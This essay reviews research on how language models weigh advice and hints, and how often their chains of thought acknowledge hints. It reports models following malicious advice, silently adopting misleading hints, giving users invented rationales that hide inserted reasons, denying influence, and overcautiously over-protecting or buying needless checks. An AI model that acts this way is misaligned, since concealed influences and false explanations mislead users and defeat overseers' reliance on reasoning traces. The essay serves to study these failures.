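The hidden adviser came with no description, so agents had to judge it by what it recommended. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) instead named the source but gave no argument. They added a sentence to 800 multiple-choice questions per model, saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was a particular option, which might be right or wrong. In another version, the source was "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". They had the models answer each question hundreds of times with and without the hint, to measure how much more often they chose the suggested option.

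They measured the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the suggested option. The table gives the average change for the two models that received the malicious hint, and shows how it would affect the probability of choosing an option that the model would otherwise choose a quarter of the time.

| Source of the hint | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B | An option chosen 25% of the time would rise to |
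|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actor | +0.44 | +0.44 | 34% |
| Dog | +2.40 | +2.08 | 79% (Qwen) or 73% (Gemma) |
| Professor | +3.86 | +3.42 | 94% (Qwen) or 91% (Gemma) |

The models ranked the sources sensibly but gave all of them too much weight. A dog's opinion about a physics question should count for nothing. The user might have mentioned the dog as a joking way to suggest an answer, which could explain why its hint had almost the same effect as the friend's. That explanation doesn't work for a malicious actor. His suggestion makes an option less likely if he knows the right answer and is trying to hide it, and a listener could reasonably ignore him if he might be bluffing, so neither assumption justifies moving towards it.

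The average of 0.44 also combines very different responses. In some cases, a model rejected the suggestion because the source had bad intentions. In others, it chose the suggested option because it mistook the sentence for an instruction from the user, an error that has little to do with trust.

Guo and colleagues also told the models how accurate the source was. If a source is right 5% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, it names any given wrong answer about 32% of the time. A rational listener would therefore move away from whatever it suggests, by 1.85 on the log-odds scale. Qwen instead moved towards the suggestion by 2.53 and Gemma by 1.52. For a source that was right 95% of the time, the rational shift is 4.04 towards the suggestion. Qwen shifted by 3.99 and Gemma by 1.91.

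Both models moved away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer, so they could respond to direct evidence against it. They failed when they had to infer that a source's support counted against an answer because the source had a poor record. Presenting the hints as part of a retrieved web page, with a warning not to rely on them, reduced the shift by 1 to 2 points but did not eliminate it.

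The researchers chose these very small models because they needed hundreds of answers to every question. A model that can run on a phone may follow a dog's advice when a much larger one would not, so the figures are weak evidence about the models that companies use as agents. The hints also came with multiple-choice questions, where a suggestion is unusually easy to adopt.

### Missing judgement or unused judgement

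The agents in *Under the Influence* often accepted actions that they rated as harmful when asked. One explanation is that they could judge the advice but didn't do so until someone asked. If so, developers could easily reduce the problem by adding a step in which the model rates the advice. If a model can't judge the advice even when asked, this step won't help, and the model will need better training or more information.

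The shopping and coding results favour the first explanation, since the agents did better when the harness acted on their ratings. The YouTube results also favour it, because adding one sentence about motives made the models' ratings more consistent. But rating an action and deciding what to do are different tasks. When deciding, the agents had to choose among several options and reply with only a letter or number, while the rating question covered one action. In Web Navigation, the rating question also defined a score of −1 as reaching a virus or wasting the path, which would draw attention to the danger.

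The adviser's argument might also have changed the agents' judgement. The harness hides the argument when it prompts the model for a rating, so its success doesn't rule out a model that judges well until it reads something persuasive. A person might likewise recognise a bad investment on paper but buy it after talking to a good salesman. If the argument did change the model's judgement, the model would have used that judgement and reached a different answer, and asking for a rating after it had read the argument would help much less.

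Testers could separate these explanations by giving every agent the same argument and varying only what happens before it acts. One group would act immediately, another would reason freely, and a third would rate the advised action first, with the argument either visible or hidden. If rating helped a lot even with the argument visible, the agents had judgement they weren't using. If it helped only with the argument hidden, the argument was distorting their judgement. The test should also include benevolent advisers, because rating might make the agents suspicious of all advice.

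A model can judge a partner accurately and still make a poor decision. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios that tested how far they would rely on an imperfect partner. Each scenario had three decisions with stated costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every point. In one scenario, the best response to a partner's success was to keep a basic contract, and the best response to a failure was to switch to one that rewarded performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Both models reacted to the evidence in the right direction but chose too much protection each time.

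The same caution led Claude Sonnet 5 to buy a test of its partner's work in 29 of 32 scenarios where the test cost more than it was worth. These models were too cautious, unlike the agents that followed malicious advice, so naive trust can't explain every failure of vigilance. The models were told explicitly that the partner could fail, which may partly explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three decision points in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 62.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, so current models can make these choices well when the rules and costs are explicit.

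Good judgement in conversation also does not predict safe action, or the reverse. Basta and colleagues also had their seven models act as customer-support agents that could change an account only for verified users. Five never broke the rule, including some that had readily abandoned correct answers under pressure. The clear rule and visible verification result seem to have protected them, whereas a disputed fact left more room for persuasion. But Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that familiar persuasion techniques made three reasoning models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse.

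Training may explain some of the misplaced trust. Robinson and colleagues suggest that models learn to trust too easily because developers reward them for satisfying users. Guo and colleagues showed that rewards can have this effect. They trained a tiny model on artificial questions and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. The model learned to follow both, though it gave the informative source more weight. Neither group showed that training caused the misplaced trust in the models they tested.

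A rating step is also least useful when the recipient most needs advice. An agent can tell from a listing that a car is suspiciously cheap, but it can't rate a supplement from a description that cites an invented trial. A pharmacist who warns against the same supplement may know something the model doesn't, and a harness that accepts only advice the model already agrees with would discard her warning. To use the warning, the model would have to recognise that she is qualified and has nothing to sell.

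## What acknowledgment rates show about a model's judgement

Many studies measure how often models that follow bad advice say openly that the advice changed their answer. Most of these studies are meant to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. The chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading it, which works only if it is faithful. A high acknowledgment rate does not necessarily show that a model can recognise improper influence.

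### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. For each question and each hint, the experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answered the same question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option.
3. Young counted the hint as an influence only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option.
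4. For those cases alone, a scorer read the chain of thought and decided whether it acknowledged the hint.

The 498 questions came from two academic tests, and the experiment took 41,832 runs with six kinds of hint. Five kinds added text to the question and changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The sixth only moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It added no text for a scorer to look for, so Young left it out of the comparison between kinds of hint.

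We can write the acknowledgment rate as a conditional probability, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

acknowledgment rate = P(the model mentions the hint | the hint changed its answer)

Step 3 can go wrong because any added sentence might disturb a model's reasoning enough to change its answer. If that happened, an explanation that didn't mention the hint would be accurate. Adding an irrelevant sentence to some of the questions would show how often this happens.

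### What the rate leaves out

The acknowledgment rate excludes every case in which the model resisted the hint. Two models in Young's experiment, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, had almost the same rate. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from Young's figures, for the 2,490 runs in which each model received a text hint.

| | MiniMax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the hinted answer | 554 | 1,193 |
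| Changed and mentioned the hint | 405 | 892 |
| Changed without mentioning it | 149 | 301 |
| Acknowledgment rate | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| Share of runs in which the hint misled it | 22% | 48% |

DeepSeek-R1 had a slightly higher acknowledgment rate, but hints misled it more than twice as often, and it had twice as many silent failures. A model that resisted every hint would have no acknowledgment rate, because the hints would have changed none of its answers. Since every hint pointed to a wrong option, the rate measures only how often a model acknowledges a hint that misled it.

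Models can also be about equally hard to mislead but differ greatly in how often they mention the misleading text. *Beyond Accuracy* added biasing text to school mathematics problems. The text changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.3% of cases for GPT-4o and 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-4o acknowledged the text 13% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 75% of the time. Acknowledgment rates alone would suggest that Claude was far more vigilant, although the two models resisted the text about equally well on these problems.

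Acknowledgment can even improve while a model becomes easier to mislead. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, showed models pictures of coloured polygons and asked for the colour of one of them. In one condition, marks on the picture pointed to a wrong answer. Another condition added a sentence that pointed to the same wrong answer. The table shows how the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded to 50 pictures that it had described correctly without any cue.

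| | Marks only | Marks and sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a cue and acknowledged one | 4 | 43 |
| Followed a cue silently | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted and acknowledged a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted silently | 3 | 1 |

The acknowledgment rate rose from 9% (4 of 44) to 88% (43 of 49), while the error rate rose from 88% to 98%. The two are connected by a simple formula:

silent failures = error rate × (1 − acknowledgment rate)

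With both cues, this gives 0.98 × 0.12, or about 12% of pictures, down from 80% with the marks alone. Silent failures fell because the model's explanations mentioned a cue more often when it was wrong, even though it made more errors. Errors rose by only five pictures, and a sentence is easier to mention than a mark on an image, so the comparison doesn't show that acknowledging cues causes errors. It does show that a fall in silent failures can be mistaken for greater resistance. Of the 49 explanations that came with errors, 35 mentioned only the sentence, so the high acknowledgment rate obscures how rarely the explanations mentioned the marks.

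### Two scorers, two sets of rates

Young started from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which introduced the six kinds of hint. That paper reported acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. The difference doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 became more open about using hints, because Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the scorers applied different criteria.

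In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases with different methods to find out how much the scorer matters. One method searched the chain of thought for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. When it found no match, three LLM judges voted. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

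| Hint | Cases | Phrases, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone found this in the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
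| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The phrase search alone gave 74.4% overall, according to Young, although the published breakdown by kind of hint implies about 82%.

The professor hint produced the largest disagreement. The first method counted an acknowledgment in 883 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. Cohen's kappa was 0.06. In a typical case, the model notes in its chain of thought that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and says that it also arrives at B. The phrase search finds a mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 finds a claim to have reached B independently. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first concerns whether the model mentions the hint and the second whether it credits the hint for its answer. Since the model did not choose B before the hint was added, its claim is doubtful, and a mention of this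 kind might mislead a reader more than no mention would.

The choice of scorer also affects broader conclusions. Young suggests that models are reluctant to admit deferring to an expert or to their own earlier answer, because those two hints had the lowest acknowledgment rates when Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring. With the other method, the professor hint has the highest rate. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest overall acknowledgment rate of the 12 models by the first method, at 98.9%, but ranks seventh by the second, at 68.3%.

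Young had no human labels to compare with either method. Rahimiakbar and colleagues had them for a small sample, and their LLM judge matched the agreed human labels in 112 of 113 judgements. Their judge only had to decide whether the explanation explicitly referred to a cue. As with the judges of sponsored recommendations, it is much easier to agree on what a text contains than on how to interpret it.

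### Hints that never reach the answer

A user may see only the final answer, which omits much of what a model writes in its chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
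| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Across models, the share of cases where the words appeared only in the chain of thought ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

This need not mean that models hide what they know. Many of the answers were a single letter, with no reasons given, good or bad. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, answered with only a letter in nearly all of its cases with the grader hint. The word lists could also have registered mentions of the hint where there were none, because they included common reasoning words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation". A chain of thought thousands of words long is much more likely to contain these words than a short answer is. Young also counted every case in which the answer matched the hint, without checking whether the answer had changed, so some of these models may have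 made the same mistake without the hint.

Some cases are harder to excuse. In one, DeepSeek-R1 favoured option B in its chain of thought on a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. It then chose the hinted option, D, and gave the user a detailed physiological explanation that was not in its reasoning. Unlike an unexplained "D", this answer gave the user a false account of why the model chose it.

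Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations directly. They asked three models for lists with a predictable member, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Einstein almost always appears. They then inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, saying it should leave Einstein out. The reason given was hatred of humans in an extreme version, and pseudo-scientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name in a plausible one. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

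| Model | Lists still including the item (extreme reason) | Lists still including the item (plausible reason) | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists, so the sentence changed the answers. The models usually gave a harmless reason, such as wanting a wider range of fields, instead of disclosing the sentence. The researchers counted a disclosure only if the model restated the inserted reason and presented it as its own, which excludes milder admissions. They also report asking the question after all 30,000 altered runs, which would include lists that still had Einstein. If so, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate of 35.3% could be as high as 63%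 among the cases where the plausible reason worked.

All three models disclosed the plausible reason much more often than the extreme one, hatred of humans. They may have omitted the hatred because they had learned that it is an unacceptable reason, in which case they at least partly recognized that the influence was improper. Or they may have treated such an uncharacteristic sentence as an error rather than as their own reason. Under either explanation, a low disclosure rate would not show that the models could not tell a good reason from a bad one.

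### Telling models that someone is watching

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would acknowledge misleading hints more often if told they were being observed. The models acknowledged the hint in 20.7% of trials with ordinary instructions and in 21.8% when told that researchers were monitoring their reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Stronger wording, such as a warning that hidden influences would be flagged, raised the rate by about six percentage points at most.

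These rates can't be compared with Young's because Mehta divided by all trials, including those in which the hint had no effect. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say what GDP stands for, and a tag marked a wrong option as verified. The model gave the right answer and didn't mention the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, though the hint hadn't influenced the answer. In the main experiment, models didn't mention the hint in 3,008 trials, but they had chosen the hinted option in only 382 of them.

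After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. With ordinary instructions, models confirmed noticing the hint 99.4% of the time, and Mehta concludes that they had chosen not to mention it. But Mehta acknowledges that the question may have inflated this figure by implying that there was a hint. Models do seem suggestible in this way, since when instructed to check for hints, they reported finding one in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

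The 99.4% figure is also hard to reconcile with another of Mehta's counts, in which models silently followed a hint and then denied it 317 times. Perhaps these models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them. A question that covers both noticing a hint and knowing that it changed the answer can't separate the two.

Mehta also told models to look for hints and to state whether they would follow or ignore them. In 660 trials, this raised acknowledgment from 51.4% to 86.4%, but the share of answers that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%, and accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. The questions were not matched between conditions, so harder questions may explain some of the change. Still, these results give no evidence that a model that acknowledges a hint is less likely to follow it.

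### From a mention to a judgement

Suppose a shopping assistant buys a sleep supplement, and its chain of thought says, "The page states that three doctors recommend this product." To conclude from this mention that the assistant can tell legitimate advice from manipulation, we would need to establish five things:

1. It mentioned the doctors' recommendation.
2. It recognised that the recommendation was influencing its choice.
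3. It judged that influence to be illegitimate.
4. That judgement governed what it bought.
5. It would do the same without being told to look for such influences.

A scorer can establish the mention, within the limits described above. Everything else requires further evidence.

People often mention a view without being influenced by it, because it is polite to show that they have listened. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took human replies to people who had asked on Reddit whether they were in the wrong, and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the replies to engage more with the person's point of view. The rewritten replies kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases, but they scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy, which are meant to detect undue deference.

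Isley and colleagues measured deference itself by giving models each dispute in two versions, one in the user's words and one as a neutral third-person account. A model scored 1 if it blamed the user less in the first version, 0 if it blamed the user more, and 0.5 if its judgement stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so knowing the user's side hardly changed their judgements, although they differed widely in how warmly they engaged with it. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When it settled on a judgement before rephrasing it, the score was 0.48 and the reply was still more receptive. A sentence such as "I can see why you think so" is therefore little help in judging whether the user's opinion changed the verdict. Researchers can find this out by comparing answers with and without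 the opinion, as they do in the hint experiment before checking whether the model mentions the hint.

A model may also mention an influence because it considers it a good reason for its answer. A professor's opinion is evidence about a chemistry question, so a student who cites it is not admitting to anything improper. A model may treat worse hints the same way. When DeepSeek-R1 received an option supposedly taken from the answer key without permission, it wrote, "I should use this information to answer correctly." Young's hint included an instruction to use the information, so the model may have been trying to follow it. A scorer would rightly count this as an acknowledgment, but the model was endorsing the hint.

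A model that acknowledges a misleading cue can resist it on one task and follow it on another. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on two kinds of picture question with misleading cues. On questions about recoloured photographs, it acknowledged the cues in 40 of 49 cases and resisted them in 38 of those 40. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, it acknowledged them in 15 of 21 cases and followed them in all 15. The samples are small, but in these results acknowledgment alone does not show whether the model followed the cue. The researchers did not label whether each explanation endorsed or rejected the cue, and they say later tests should.

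A model may follow a hint even after explicitly judging it to be wrong. In one case from *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, which made A the correct option. It then noted that the answer key listed C, and chose C. Similarly, the agents tested by Robinson and colleagues acted on advice that they themselves rated as harmful.

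The acknowledgment rate is a poor basis for inferring good judgement because it leaves out the cases in which a model successfully rejects bad advice. If a model judges a misleading hint to be illegitimate and acts on that judgement, its answer does not change, and the case is excluded from the calculation. In every remaining case, the model either did not make that judgement or did not act on it. A high rate could still suggest that the model hides little.

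Acknowledgment rates measured after a model is told to look for hints do not show how often it acknowledges them by default. The models Mehta tested acknowledged nearly every hint when told to search for them and about a fifth otherwise. The default matters because users will rarely warn a shopping assistant about each paid recommendation. In the picture experiments, asking models for evidence and acknowledgment had no consistent benefit. On 65 recoloured photographs, such a request raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

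### What silence shows

Acknowledgment rates are still useful. A specific mention shows that the model registered the cue, so its behaviour can't be explained by a failure to notice it. The user can also act on the mention. If the shopping assistant says that it relied on three doctors quoted by the seller, the user can check who they are. In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without a reasoning step, which made them easier to supervise.

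Whether a model mentions a hint may also reflect a judgement in some settings. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may flag hints it judges unreliable, or it may have nothing to discuss when a hint agrees with its own working. In either case, a test that uses only harmful hints would miss the difference.

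Failing to mention something that influenced an answer is a reporting failure, whatever the cause. If a user reads a model's argument for a supplement without learning that the seller's page changed the recommendation, they can't correct for that influence. But the failure may lie in what the model writes rather than in how it judges advice.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of operations, and a short text has to leave most of them out. To test this, the researchers drew 128 answers per question from small models and calculated the chance that at least one answer in a smaller set mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with a professor hint, the chance reached nearly 90% in sets of 16. Drawing more answers would not raise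 the chance if the model always left the hint out.

However, a user normally sees only one answer. If each answer independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 90% of the time, but a user who saw a single answer would still have an 87% chance of getting one that omitted it. Two Llama models stayed below 50% even with 16 answers, and extra answers hardly helped with hints in data tags or visual marks. The result shows that some models can mention a hint they usually omit, which is useful to a tester who can run a question many times.

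Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. This fits the idea that a hint has many small effects, such as making the model slightly more likely to recall a fact that supports the hinted option, or slightly less likely to double-check a step that favours it. Suppose a chain of thought involves eleven such choices, and the majority determines the answer. If each choice favours the hinted option 40% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it, the chance of the model choosing that option doubles from 25% to 50%. No single step would look odd, and the model would never have decided to follow the hint or to conceal it.

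The idea of small nudges can't explain a case such as the bronchus question, where the model openly gave way. Where the idea applies, it makes the model's failure to mention the hint less suspicious but harder to fix. Like the people who missed a chatbot's product placements, a model can't report an influence it hasn't noticed, and a careful person might accept each argument in its chain of thought. A tester could look for nudges by copying the first half of a chain of thought written with the hint into a prompt without it. If the model then reached the hinted answer more often than usual, the influence would already be present in those ordinary-looking sentences.

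A hint experiment that measured judgement would need good hints as well as bad ones, and it would score how the answers changed before checking whether the model mentioned the hints. Rahimiakbar and colleagues ran part of such a test on 100 polygon pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right colour in 50 of them without cues, in 91 when marks indicated the right answer, and in 4 when marks indicated a wrong one. It followed the marks almost regardless of whether they were right, which would be poor judgement even if it had acknowledged every one of them.
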